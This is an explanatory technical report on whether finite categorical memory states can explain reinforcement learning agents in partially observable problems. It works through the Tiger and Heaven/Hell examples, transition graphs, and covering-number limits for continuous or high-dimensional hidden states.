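# Limits of categorical latent states for explaining continuous or high-dimensional hidden states in reinforcement learning agents

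## What is a hidden state, and how can a few categories explain it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from rewards. At every step the agent receives an observation from its environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts it learns to prefer actions that lead to more reward. This method has worked very well in games such as Go, where both players see the whole board. In most practical problems, the agent observes only part of its environment. A self-driving car can't see everything on the road around it, and a robot in an office building may stand at a corner that looks exactly like the corner one floor up.

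An agent in such a position has to keep some record of what it has seen and done, which makes its behaviour hard to explain. An observer can see the agent's observations and actions, but the same observation may lead to different actions depending on what is in its memory. One remedy is to build the agent so that its memory can take only a few values. A person can then draw each value as a node and each change of value as an arrow, and see from the graph what the agent keeps track of. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, trained agents of this kind on two small problems and drew the graphs. They expected difficulty with hidden quantities that are continuous, such as speed or temperature, or that have many dimensions. How serious this difficulty is depends on what the categories stand for.

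### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical description of a decision problem with hidden parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions:

- the transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
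- the reward function $R(s,a)$, the reward to expect from action $a$ in state $s$;
- the observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives an observation $o$ but never the environment's true state $s$. The hidden state is the part of $s$ that the agent cannot observe.

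The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their example, is about as small as a POMDP can be. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The hidden state has two values, tiger left and tiger right. The agent can either open a door or listen. Listening carries a small penalty and indicates the wrong door 15% of the time.

Since a single report can mislead, the agent needs more than a best guess. It needs a belief: the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

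$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts the environment's state after the action. The factor $O$ then weights each possible state by how likely it makes the new observation, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go in the opposite direction. The agent starts by assigning probability one third to each ordinary square. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, should become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they should become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although every square it has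 seen looked the same.

A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that further details of the past would give the agent no more information about the present state. An agent that acts on its belief can therefore act optimally. But a belief is continuous even when the hidden state is discrete. In Tiger it is one number between 0 and 1, and with $n$ hidden states it takes $n-1$ numbers. The question of how to get from a continuous belief to a finite graph therefore arises even in the smallest examples, where the environment itself is discrete.

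For some problems, Kaelbling and colleagues can replace the exact belief with a finite set of categories. For any fixed number of remaining steps, the set of possible beliefs divides into regions, each with a single best plan, so the agent only needs to know which region its belief lies in. If the division settles into a finite number of regions as the number of steps grows, each region becomes a node labelled with an action, and each observation becomes an arrow to the next node. The result, which they call a plan graph, is a finite-state controller, meaning a policy whose memory is a finite set of nodes, with rules for acting and for moving between them. For Tiger, under their rewards, the graph amounts to listening until one side leads the other by two reports, then opening the opposite door.

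This is the best case for explanation by categories. The graph loses nothing relevant to behaviour, because beliefs that share a node require the same behaviour now and later. But the graph requires a full model of the environment and an exact solution. Ahilan (2023) notes in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* that even updating the belief is computationally intractable in practice for any problem of reasonable size. Agents that learn from experience alone need another form of memory.

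### Three meanings of one phrase

The most common choice for an agent's memory is a recurrent neural network. At each step, the network computes a new list of real numbers, called the memory vector, from the previous list and the latest observation. Nobody designs the entries. Training adjusts how the network computes them so that the agent earns more reward or predicts better, and a single entry need not correspond to anything a person could name.

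Much of the literature calls the memory vector a "hidden state" because it sits in the network's hidden layers. The phrase can also mean the unobserved part of the environment, and sometimes the agent's estimate of it. Nishimori and colleagues use it both for what the agent must estimate and for the activations of recurrent networks. When they write about explaining "estimated hidden states", they mean the agent's estimate. The table separates these meanings.

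| What authors call the "hidden state" | In the Tiger problem | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| The part of the environment's true state that the agent cannot observe | The tiger is behind the left door | Hidden state |
| The probabilities that follow from what the agent has observed and done | 0.85 for left, 0.15 for right | Belief |
| The numbers that a recurrent network carries forward | A list of, say, 64 real numbers | Memory vector |

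Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions and measured how much information their memory vectors shared with the belief. During training, the shared information rose for hidden variables that mattered to good control and fell for those that did not. Agents whose memory vectors shared more information with the belief also earned more reward. A memory vector can thus come to carry much of the relevant belief without being explicitly trained to do so. However, this is an empirical finding about trained networks, and the definition of a memory vector does not guarantee it.

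Some researchers build the belief into the network's architecture. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an RWKV recurrent network whose memory feeds the policy through two learned statistics, one for location and one for uncertainty. Here, "belief state" means this fixed-size pair, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues use the term for the full distribution over hidden states.

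Nishimori and colleagues instead give their agent an internal state, a memory variable that takes one of $K$ values. It is a categorical latent, which means a learned, unobserved variable whose values have no order and no distance between them. The numbers are only labels, so internal state 3 is no closer to 4 than to 9.

### IState-GPOMDP, the earlier algorithm

The idea of learning such a memory by trial and error is about twenty years older. Aberdeen and Baxter (2002), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, gave an agent a finite set of internal states and two rules with learned parameters $\phi$ and $\theta$. The memory rule $\omega(h \mid \phi, g, y)$ gives the probability of moving from internal state $g$ to internal state $h$ on observation $y$. The action rule $\mu(u \mid \theta, h, y)$ gives the probability of action $u$ in the new internal state. (Nishimori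 and colleagues use $y$ for the internal state instead.)

IState-GPOMDP needs no model of the environment. It is a policy-gradient method, so the agent tries actions and then changes its parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. After each step, the algorithm computes how a small change in $\phi$ would have made the latest memory transition more likely, and how a small change in $\theta$ would have done the same for the latest action. It adds these results to two running records in which older choices fade. When a reward arrives, the algorithm credits it to the choices still in the records.

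Aberdeen and Baxter describe the outcome as an "automatic quantisation" of the space of beliefs. Quantisation means replacing a continuous value with a member of a finite set, usually the nearest one. Here the grouping depends on reward instead of nearness, so histories end up in the same internal state when treating them alike reduces the agent's reward only slightly. With enough internal states, the best available policy can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but training may not find it.

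In Aberdeen and Baxter's version of the Heaven/Hell problem, an agent starts in one of two mirror-image worlds, must visit a signpost to learn which one it is in, and must remember the answer until it reaches a junction. Three internal states are enough in theory, but they gave the agent 20. When each internal state could lead to any other, none of ten runs succeeded. When each could lead to only three others, chosen at random, eight of ten runs passed Aberdeen and Baxter's threshold, and the best reached the optimum of one reward every 11 steps.

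They trace the failures to a region where the gradient vanishes. If the actions do not yet depend on the internal state, and the next internal state does not depend on the current one, then no small change to the memory rule alters the reward, so the algorithm has no gradient to follow. Small random starting values put an agent almost exactly in this region. Restricting the connections helps because different histories then lead to different internal states from the start, and the action rule can learn to respond to those differences. So even in a problem that requires very little memory, having enough categories did not ensure that the agent learned to use them.

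A second test, with a robot in a 209-state maze, shows how a few categories can help. The robot's actions failed 12% of the time, and 12% of its observations were wrong. The table gives average reward per step, multiplied by 100, over ten runs.

| Agent | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| IState-GPOMDP, 5 internal states | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| IState-GPOMDP, 10 internal states | 2.18 | 2.37 |
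| IState-GPOMDP, 20 internal states (three connections each) | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| Full belief, computed from a model | 2.67 | 3.65 |
| True state visible | 4.93 | 5.01 |

With five internal states, the agent achieves about half of the mean gain that the full belief gives over no memory. Going from 5 to 20 adds almost nothing. Aberdeen and Baxter attribute this to training, since they did not lengthen the gradient estimation as they added internal states. A variant that used the same environment model and computed the gradient without sampling reached a mean of 2.89 with 20 internal states, so the controller could represent better policies.

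### One network in place of two

Nishimori and colleagues start from IState-GPOMDP and change how the parts fit together. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $y_t$ for the internal state. Their agent has an internal-state model and a policy:

$$\xi_\phi(y_t \mid o_{t-1}, y_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, y_t)$$

At the start of an episode, the internal state is 0. At each later step, the agent feeds the previous observation and the previous internal state into $\xi$, which returns a probability for each of the $K$ values, and samples the new internal state from these probabilities. It then feeds the new state and the current observation into $\pi$, which returns a probability for each action. The internal state therefore carries information from earlier steps, while the policy receives the current observation directly. In Aberdeen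 and Baxter's design, by contrast, the agent updates its memory with the current observation before it acts.

The product of the two models is the probability of choosing this internal state and this action together. Nishimori and colleagues treat that product as one policy $\pi_\psi$, with a single set of parameters $\psi$ in a single network, and train it by the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\psi J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a_t, y_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, y_{t-1})\; R_\tau\right]$$

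$R_\tau$ is the total reward of the episode. The update makes every choice in a good episode more likely, including the choices of internal state, and every choice in a bad episode less likely. The internal states have no preassigned meanings, and a state acquires one only because distinguishing it from the others helped the agent earn reward. This estimator is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, applied to an action enlarged to include the choice of internal state.

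Treating the two models jointly changes the mathematics only where they share parameters. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if $\xi$ and $\pi$ share no parameters, the joint gradient splits into the two separate gradients that Nishimori and colleagues give for IState-GPOMDP. The benefits they name are practical. A programmer can apply an existing policy-gradient method by changing only the network, and there are fewer settings to tune. They also maximise the total reward of a finite episode, whereas Aberdeen and Baxter's older method maximises average reward over an unlimited run.

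### Turning rollouts into a graph

After training, Nishimori and colleagues convert the agent's behaviour into a transition graph in three steps.

1. Run the trained agent and record the observation, the internal state and the action at every step. They collected 10,000 rollouts, that is, complete runs of the task, and had the agent take its most probable action each time.
2. Count how often each pair of observation and internal state follows each other pair, ignoring the actions. The counts give an empirical transition matrix.
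3. Remove the pairs that the agent never reaches, and draw the rest as nodes with arrows between them.

The agent always took its most probable action in these rollouts, so each node has one action, which they write on the node. For an agent that acts partly at random, they propose putting a table of action probabilities beside the graph.

Each node pairs $o_t$ with $y_t$ because the policy uses both to determine what the agent will do. An arrow from one pair to the next combines the agent's rule for updating its memory with the process by which the environment generates the next observation. That process depends on a hidden state that the graph doesn't show, so the frequencies on the arrows are averages over hidden states. An arrow reliably shows only the memory update, which is the internal state the agent moves to from a given internal state after a given observation.

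Nishimori and colleagues compare their graph to the plan graph that Kaelbling and colleagues published in 1998. Kaelbling and colleagues derived theirs by solving a known model, and its nodes are regions of belief. Nishimori and colleagues made theirs by watching a trained agent, and its nodes contain whatever the training produced. The agent's memory is discrete from the start, so the graph does not have to approximate a continuous memory, as it must when researchers divide the memory of an already trained network into discrete states.

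### Heaven/Hell with two internal states

In Nishimori and colleagues' version, the agent starts on a tile that shows whether heaven is at the left or the right end of the map. On every other tile it sees its own position, but the entry for heaven's position is −1. The reward is 1 for reaching heaven, −1 for reaching hell, and −0.01 for each step. The agent has to remember one bit of information from the start to the branching point, so it needs only two internal states.

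A memoryless agent cannot do this, because it receives the same observation at the branching point in both cases, and any action it takes there is right half the time. For comparison, Nishimori and colleagues trained plain REINFORCE with no internal state, and it stayed at chance level. Both the separate and the joint method did better.

The graph shows that one internal state corresponds to heaven on the left and the other to heaven on the right. The agent keeps that state until it reaches the branch, then turns accordingly. The graph also unexpectedly revealed that when heaven is on the right, the agent stays on the start tile for one step before it sets off. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that the policy is not optimal. The wasted step reduces the reward by only 0.01 in a task where success gives a reward of 1, so the loss is easy to miss in a plot of average reward. In the graph, the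 delay appears as an extra node on one of two otherwise similar paths.

### Tiger with ten internal states

Tiger also requires the agent to accumulate evidence, not just store it. Nishimori and colleagues gave the agent ten internal states and rewards of 0.1 for opening the right door, −1 for opening the tiger's door and −0.01 for listening. REINFORCE again stayed at chance, and the two methods with internal states beat it. They concluded from the graph that when the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two or more times in a row, it opens the other door.

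The problem is small enough to work out by hand whether that rule is good. The figures below are calculated from the stated rewards and do not appear in the paper. They assume that an episode ends when a door opens and leaves enough time to listen.

Each report is right with probability 0.85, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the side it names by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A report for the other side cancels it. The belief therefore depends only on the net lead, the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other. After a lead of $n$ the probability that the leading side is correct is

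$$b_n = \frac{0.85^n}{0.85^n + 0.15^n}$$

which gives 0.85 for a lead of one, 0.970 for two and 0.995 for three. Opening a door at belief $b$ earns $0.1b - (1-b)$ on average, or $1.1b - 1$, and this is positive only when $b$ exceeds 0.909. A lead of one is not enough.

Listening also carries a penalty. Each report moves the lead towards the truth by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, and when the agent stops, its lead towards the truth averages $n(2b_n - 1)$. Dividing this final average by 0.7 gives the average number of reports the agent needs.

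| Agent opens at a net lead of | Belief | Average reward from opening | Average number of listens | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −0.065 | 1.00 | −0.075 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.067 | 2.68 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.094 | 4.24 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 5.70 | 0.042 |

The best threshold is three. An agent that stops at two gives up 0.012 per episode, more than a fifth of what it could earn. The first row also explains the result for REINFORCE. An agent without memory can act only on the latest report, which gives it a belief of 0.85, so it loses on average whenever it opens a door.

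Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two was optimal, because their game continues after a door is opened. Their rewards of 10, −100 and −1 are the ones used here multiplied by 100, and their reports are equally reliable. But in their version the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening and later rewards count for less, so waiting for a third confirmation delays the next round. Dividing the values in the table by the length of a round, including the step that opens the door, gives 0.0108 per step for a lead of two and 0.0098 for a lead of three, which reverses their order. Whether a graph shows good behaviour therefore depends on the objective as well as on the graph.

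The rule that Nishimori and colleagues report also differs slightly from waiting for a lead of two. If the agent hears left, right, right, it has heard the tiger on the right twice in a row, but the net lead is only one. The belief is then 0.85, at which opening a door loses 0.065 on average. An agent that opened after any two matching reports in a row would choose the correct door 95.2% of the time and earn about 0.023 per episode, a little over half of what it would earn by waiting for a lead of two. Because "two or more" could mean that the trained agent sometimes waits longer, the 0.023 figure is based on the simplest reading of the rule and is not a measurement of the agent.

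Both rules need only three memory values, because the policy also receives the newest report directly. For the run of two, the values stand for no report yet, last report left and last report right. For the lead of two, they stand for an even score, left ahead by one and right ahead by one. The rules differ when the agent has heard left once and now hears right. Its memory changes to "last report right" under the first rule and returns to the even score under the second. This difference is easy to check in a transition graph, where it is the destination of a single arrow, but in a memory vector it would be spread over many numbers.

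The better rule, a lead of three, needs five memory values, and the agent had ten, so the agent's shortfall did not come from a lack of categories. Training produced a simpler rule that already beat chance. Similarly, Aberdeen and Baxter's controllers with 20 internal states did no better than those with 10.

The agent does need more memory as the evidence gets worse. Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 and found that the agent then has to wait for a lead of five, even though the hidden state still has only two values. They add that no one knew of a bound on the size of an optimal plan graph in terms of the size of the problem. The number of hidden states therefore does not reliably predict how many nodes an explanation will need.

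### Where the method stops

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the internal state follows a categorical distribution restricts their method to relatively simple tasks. They write that if the space of hidden states is continuous or has many dimensions, it becomes difficult to estimate the hidden states and to explain the estimates in a form that people can interpret. They leave such tasks to future work. Their experiments don't test either difficulty, because the hidden state has two values in both tasks.

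The graph also assumes that the same observations recur, which the paper does not list as a limitation. Each node is a pair of an observation and an internal state, and the counting in the second step works only if the same pairs recur often. Tiger has three observations (left, right and an initial blank), so with ten internal states there can be at most 30 nodes. A camera image or a joint-angle reading hardly ever repeats exactly, so nearly every pair would occur once and the graph would just list the recorded episodes, even if the internal state had only two values and the agent used them perfectly. Someone would first have to group the observations, and the explanation would then depend on that grouping too. Learning does not have this problem, because a neural network can take continuous inputs. Aberdeen and Baxter, who also assume finite sets, say that extending their theory to infinite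 POMDPs is fairly straightforward, though it makes the mathematics more complex.

Reale and Russell (2022) adopt a similar restriction in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*. They study hidden parameters, which are hidden states that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as the friction of a floor. They acknowledge that many environments contain several such parameters, some continuous and some discrete, but limit their study to a single discrete one. Their experiments go slightly beyond this limit, because although gravity in one task and motor strength in another take three values each, a drone's payload and the surrounding temperature come from continuous ranges. For these, they trained a network to place each episode in a continuous space, where distance reflects how differently the system behaves, instead of sorting episodes into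 categories. When they plotted the episodes with different payloads, the points formed a one-dimensional curve.

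## How many categories does a continuous hidden state need?

A single continuous quantity, such as a drone's payload, can be represented with few categories. Ten equal intervals are enough to specify any payload to within 5% of its range, and a graph with ten categories is still readable. Several quantities together are harder to represent because each interval of one can occur with any interval of the others.

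Suppose that the hidden state consists of $d$ numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is then a point in a unit cube with $d$ dimensions. Cutting every side of the cube into $n$ equal intervals produces

$$N = n^d$$

cells, and the centre of each cell can stand for all the points in it. The points farthest from the centre are the corners of the cell. A corner differs from the centre by $1/(2n)$ along each of the $d$ sides, so by Pythagoras' theorem it lies $\sqrt{d}/(2n)$ away. Since $n = N^{1/d}$, this distance, the covering radius, is

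$$\varepsilon_N = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,N^{-1/d}$$

The table gives the number of cells for a covering radius of 0.05. Its last column is a lower limit on the number of categories for any way of dividing the cube, including a grid. Each category has to fit inside a ball of radius 0.05, so the number of categories must be at least the volume of the cube divided by the volume of one ball.

| Hidden numbers ($d$) | Intervals per side | Cells in the grid | Lower limit for any division |
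|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 | 128 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 | about 32,000 |
| 8 | 29 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | about 6 × 10⁹ |

Even an object sliding across a table has four such numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. Part of the growth comes from keeping the radius fixed, which requires more intervals per side as $d$ rises. But a more lenient standard of ten intervals per side still gives 100 million cells in eight dimensions. Doubling the number of categories in eight dimensions shrinks the radius by only about 8%.

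### What a finite set of categories can guarantee

The nodes of a graph represent where the hidden state is, and the arrows are used to predict where it goes next. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) prove in *LpWM* that, under certain conditions, a finite graph can make these predictions to any accuracy. They use one-hot codes, which are lists of $N$ numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Such a code carries the same information as a categorical variable with $N$ values.

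Let $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$ describe how the environment's state changes under an action. According to their Proposition 1, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite one-hot code, with a fixed set of transitions for each action, whose one-step prediction error is at most $(L+1)\varepsilon$. Here $L$ is a constant such that any two states a distance $r$ apart have successors at most $Lr$ apart under the same action.

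The proof shows how to build the graph:

1. Choose finitely many representative states, so that every possible state lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them.
2. Replace the current state with its representative. This introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Apply the true rule $f$ to the representative. The error can grow to $L\varepsilon$.
4. Replace the result with a representative again, which adds at most another $\varepsilon$.

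Corollary 1 applies this to the grid on the unit cube. The one-step error is then at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,(L+1)\,N^{-1/d}$$

and after $H$ steps, with the graph running on its own predictions, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,N^{-1/d}\sum_{k=0}^{H} L^k$$

The sum matters a great deal when a person wants to follow an explanation over many steps. With a covering radius of 0.05 and $L = 0.5$, the total error over 20 steps stays below 0.1, because nearby states converge and old errors die out. If $L = 1$, the limit is 1.05, which is longer than a side of the cube and so almost useless as a guarantee. If $L = 1.1$, the limit is 64 times the radius, or 3.2. Bringing it back to 0.05 requires cells 64 times finer along each side, which with four hidden numbers means almost 17 million times as many cells. These are worst-case limits, and the errors on a typical run may be much smaller.

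The conditions of the theorem exclude some ordinary situations.

- The state space must be compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. If a position could drift away without limit, no finite set of representatives would stay near it.
- The constant $L$ must be finite. A ball that rolls towards the edge of a table either stops just short or falls, so two almost identical states can have very different successors. No refinement of the cells removes the error at such a boundary.
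- The dynamics must be deterministic. With random disturbances, one category can lead to several others, and the arrows need probabilities.
- The encoder must receive the true state. The theorem therefore leaves out the problem of estimating a hidden state from observations.

Actions may be continuous, but each action then has its own set of arrows, so anyone drawing the graph has to group the actions as well.

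The same formula shows that, for any fixed $d$, the error goes to zero as $N$ grows, so a finite graph can approximate any continuous system that meets the conditions as closely as desired. But the exponent $-1/d$ makes the required $N$ grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Kuang and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality and consider exact one-hot codes of that size infeasible to train. They cite the result as a reason to study sparse codes, in which many entries can be active at once. Their formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it cannot rule out a smaller graph. The volume argument behind the last column of the table does rule it out, at least for a graph from which a person could read off every possible state to within the stated radius.

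### Beliefs are continuous even when hidden states are not

The agent acts on its belief. The possible beliefs about $m$ hidden states form a simplex with $m-1$ dimensions, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four.

Counting cells in a simplex gives much the same result as counting them in a cube. Rounding all probabilities to multiples of one tenth leaves 11 possible beliefs about two hidden states, 286 about four and 92,378 about ten. Even at this coarse resolution, a complete graph of beliefs would have too many nodes for anyone to read in a problem with only ten discrete hidden states.

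For a continuous hidden state, the belief is a probability density. Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, write the belief update with an integral in place of the sum over states. A density can have any shape, so no list of numbers of fixed length can describe every density, and Zhang and Liu, in an extended abstract on continuous-state POMDPs, call the belief space infinite-dimensional. One exception is when the dynamics are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. A normally distributed belief then stays normal, and its means, variances and covariances describe it fully. But for four hidden quantities these come to 14 numbers, so the belief still has more dimensions than the hidden state.

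### Tiger with a growl of varying loudness

For this report, we modified the Tiger problem slightly to illustrate what happens when the evidence is continuous. The hidden state still has two values, but when the agent listens, it now hears a number $x$, which is positive when the growl seems to come from the left. $x$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1.036 if the tiger is on the left or −1.036 if it is on the right. The sign of $x$ therefore indicates the correct side 85% of the time, as the reports did in the original problem.

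The belief is easiest to follow as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "left" divided by the probability of "right". In the original problem, each report moves the log-odds up or down by 1.73, so the agent only has to count reports. In the new version, Bayes' rule adds about $2.07x$. A loud growl of 1.5 from the left adds 3.11 and a faint one of 0.2 adds 0.41, although both would have been the same report in the original problem. The log-odds can now take any real value, so no finite counter can store them exactly.

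A coarser memory is not enough to choose the right action every time. The best policy is to keep listening until the log-odds pass some threshold $c$ in either direction, then open the door less likely to hide the tiger. Suppose two histories leave the log-odds at 1.00 and 1.10. If the next growl adds between $c - 1.10$ and $c - 1.00$, the agent should listen again after the first history but open a door after the second. Growls in that range do occur, so the two histories need different memory values. The same argument applies to any two log-odds values below the threshold, however close, so an exactly optimal agent needs infinitely many memory values.

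Merging the two histories, however, loses very little reward. It changes the agent's action only after a narrow range of growls, when the belief is so near the threshold that opening and listening have almost the same expected reward. The chance of a mistake and the reward lost per mistake both shrink in proportion to the width of the categories, so the average loss falls roughly with the square of the width. An agent that ignores loudness and only counts lefts and rights, with five memory values and a threshold of three, earns 0.052 per episode, exactly as in the original problem. No agent can earn more than 0.09, because it has to listen at least once before it opens a door. Infinite memory would therefore add less than 0.04 per episode.

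### When finite memory is enough

An optimal policy can need infinite memory even when there are only finitely many possible observations. Suppose Tiger has two kinds of report, clear ones that are right 85% of the time and faint ones that are right 65% of the time, and the agent can tell them apart. Clear reports move the log-odds by 1.73 and faint ones by 0.62. No whole number of clear steps equals a whole number of faint steps, so the log-odds can take infinitely many values between the two thresholds. For any two of those values, some sequence of later reports moves one past a threshold and leaves the other short of it. The optimal policy therefore needs infinite memory, although the problem has only two hidden states, four reports and three actions.

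Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that POMDPs are intractable in general partly because they may require infinite memory. They add that, over an unlimited horizon, it is undecidable whether some finite-state controller reaches a given value, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every problem. Therefore, no general formula can compute from a problem's description how many nodes are enough to reach a value that some finite controller can reach. If one could, searching all controllers up to that size would settle the question. For problems of this general kind, this explains why Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no bound on the size of an optimal plan graph.

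Finite memory suffices when the exact solution yields a finite plan graph, as it did for some of the problems Kaelbling and colleagues studied. It also suffices when only finitely many beliefs can arise before the agent stops, as in the original Tiger problem.

Finitely many categories are also enough when the task has a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, because each possible history could be its own category. Such a task can still be hard to solve. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that solving a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

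An agent with finite memory can come close to the optimum whenever later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, everything after step 90 contributes less than 1% of the largest possible total, so the agent can ignore it. But even with only two possible observations per step, there are about 10²⁷ sequences of 90 observations. A graph with one node for each sequence would explain nothing, so a useful graph has to merge sequences into shared nodes.

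### Keeping only the distinctions that change the action

The counts so far are for a graph that must represent every hidden state, or every belief, to the same accuracy. But an explanation of an agent only has to show why it acts as it does. If two hidden states never lead the agent to act differently, now or later, they can share a category without weakening the explanation. The number of categories needed then depends on the agent's behaviour rather than the size of the space.

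Hoey and Poupart (2005), in *Solving POMDPs with Continuous or Large Discrete Observation Spaces*, develop this idea for observations. They point out that only observations that would change the policy need separate categories, so the decision problem determines a lossless division. They find this division while computing the policy, whereas the usual approach had been to cut a continuous observation into intervals beforehand, which can put the boundaries in the wrong places. They demonstrate the method on a toy example and a realistic assisted-living task, and report that the resulting categories show which features matter.

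In the version of Tiger with loudness, an agent that counts only to three needs just the sign of each growl. Dividing growls into two categories therefore loses nothing that matters to that agent, though it would lose information for the optimal agent, which is affected by every difference in loudness. The number of categories an explanation needs depends on which agent it explains, and a trained agent with a simple rule may be easier to explain than an optimal one.

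The condition needs the words "now or later". Grouping the agent's situations in Heaven/Hell by current action alone would merge the two cases on the way to the branch, so the categories could not explain the turn there. The categories have to predict the next category as well as the current action, and every finite memory failed in the modified Tiger because it could not meet this requirement.

### How much of the belief space an agent visits

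Fewer categories may also be enough because an agent may visit only a small part of the space. If its hidden states all lie along a curve of length 3 inside the eight-dimensional cube, a radius of 0.05 requires only 30 categories instead of 500 billion, since each can cover a stretch of length 0.1.

Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, examined how far this explains the success of planning algorithms that work with a sample of beliefs. They used the covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius $\delta$ that together contain every belief in a given set. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities. The relevant set is the reachable space, which contains every belief that can follow from the starting belief under some sequence of actions and observations.

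They prove in their first theorem that a planner can approximate the optimal value at the starting belief in time polynomial in this covering number. The algorithm in the proof searches through possible futures. When it reaches a belief within $\delta$ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the earlier value and stops searching from that belief. This adds little error when $\delta$ is small, because the optimal values of two beliefs a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

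Hsu and colleagues' main example is Tag, in which a robot searches a grid of 29 cells for a target that tends to move away. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, yet two years after its introduction an algorithm found an approximate solution in less than a minute. Hsu and colleagues sampled the reachable beliefs and found that they span at least 860 dimensions, so a low-dimensional belief space does not explain the speed.

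The simplification is possible because the robot knows its own position. Only the target's position is uncertain, so the reachable beliefs form 29 separate pieces of 29 dimensions each, plus 29 single points for the cases in which the robot has tagged the target. The covering number is therefore at most $30\,(30/\delta)^{30}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is about 10⁷⁶, whereas the same calculation without the known position gives more than 10³⁴⁰⁰. Even 10⁷⁶ categories are far too many to draw, but this is only an upper limit. Planners solve Tag quickly, which suggests that good behaviour depends on far fewer distinctions.

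Other properties also reduce the covering number. Very informative observations leave only a few hidden states possible at a time, so most entries of the belief are zero. Very uninformative observations can produce smooth beliefs that a few basis functions can describe. If a robot moves across open ground without observing anything, its belief may depend only on how many times it has moved in each direction, not on the order of the moves. Zhang, Littman and Chen, in *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning*, likewise consider the number of states at best a weak measure of difficulty. Zhang and Liu extend the approach to some continuous-state POMDPs by first dividing the state space into parts.

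An agent that behaves well usually visits only part of the reachable space. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the optimal value is NP-hard even when the beliefs visited under an optimal policy have a small cover. In their proof, a searcher looks for a target hidden at random in a network. The best route passes through only a few beliefs, but finding it means solving a classic hard problem, which is to find a route that visits every point of the network exactly once. The calculation becomes easy if someone supplies a suitable cover. This is encouraging for explanation, because a trained agent's policy is already fixed, and an observer can run the agent and record the beliefs it visits.

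### Where a short graph remains out of reach

A small cover preserves reward better than it preserves an explanation of the agent's hidden state. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, merge nearby beliefs to estimate a policy's performance from data that another policy collected. Their analysis assumes that the policy's action probabilities and long-run value change gradually with the belief. They argue that a good policy should treat similar beliefs similarly, but concede that the constants in these assumptions can be exponentially large in the worst case.

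The best policy for Tiger with loudness violates the first assumption. It always listens on one side of the threshold and always opens a door on the other, and the agent can reach beliefs arbitrarily close to the threshold on both sides. The policy's value still changes gradually there. Merging beliefs across the threshold therefore predicts the reward quite well but predicts the wrong action for some of those beliefs. An explanation needs category boundaries that follow the agent's decisions, and equal balls don't provide them.

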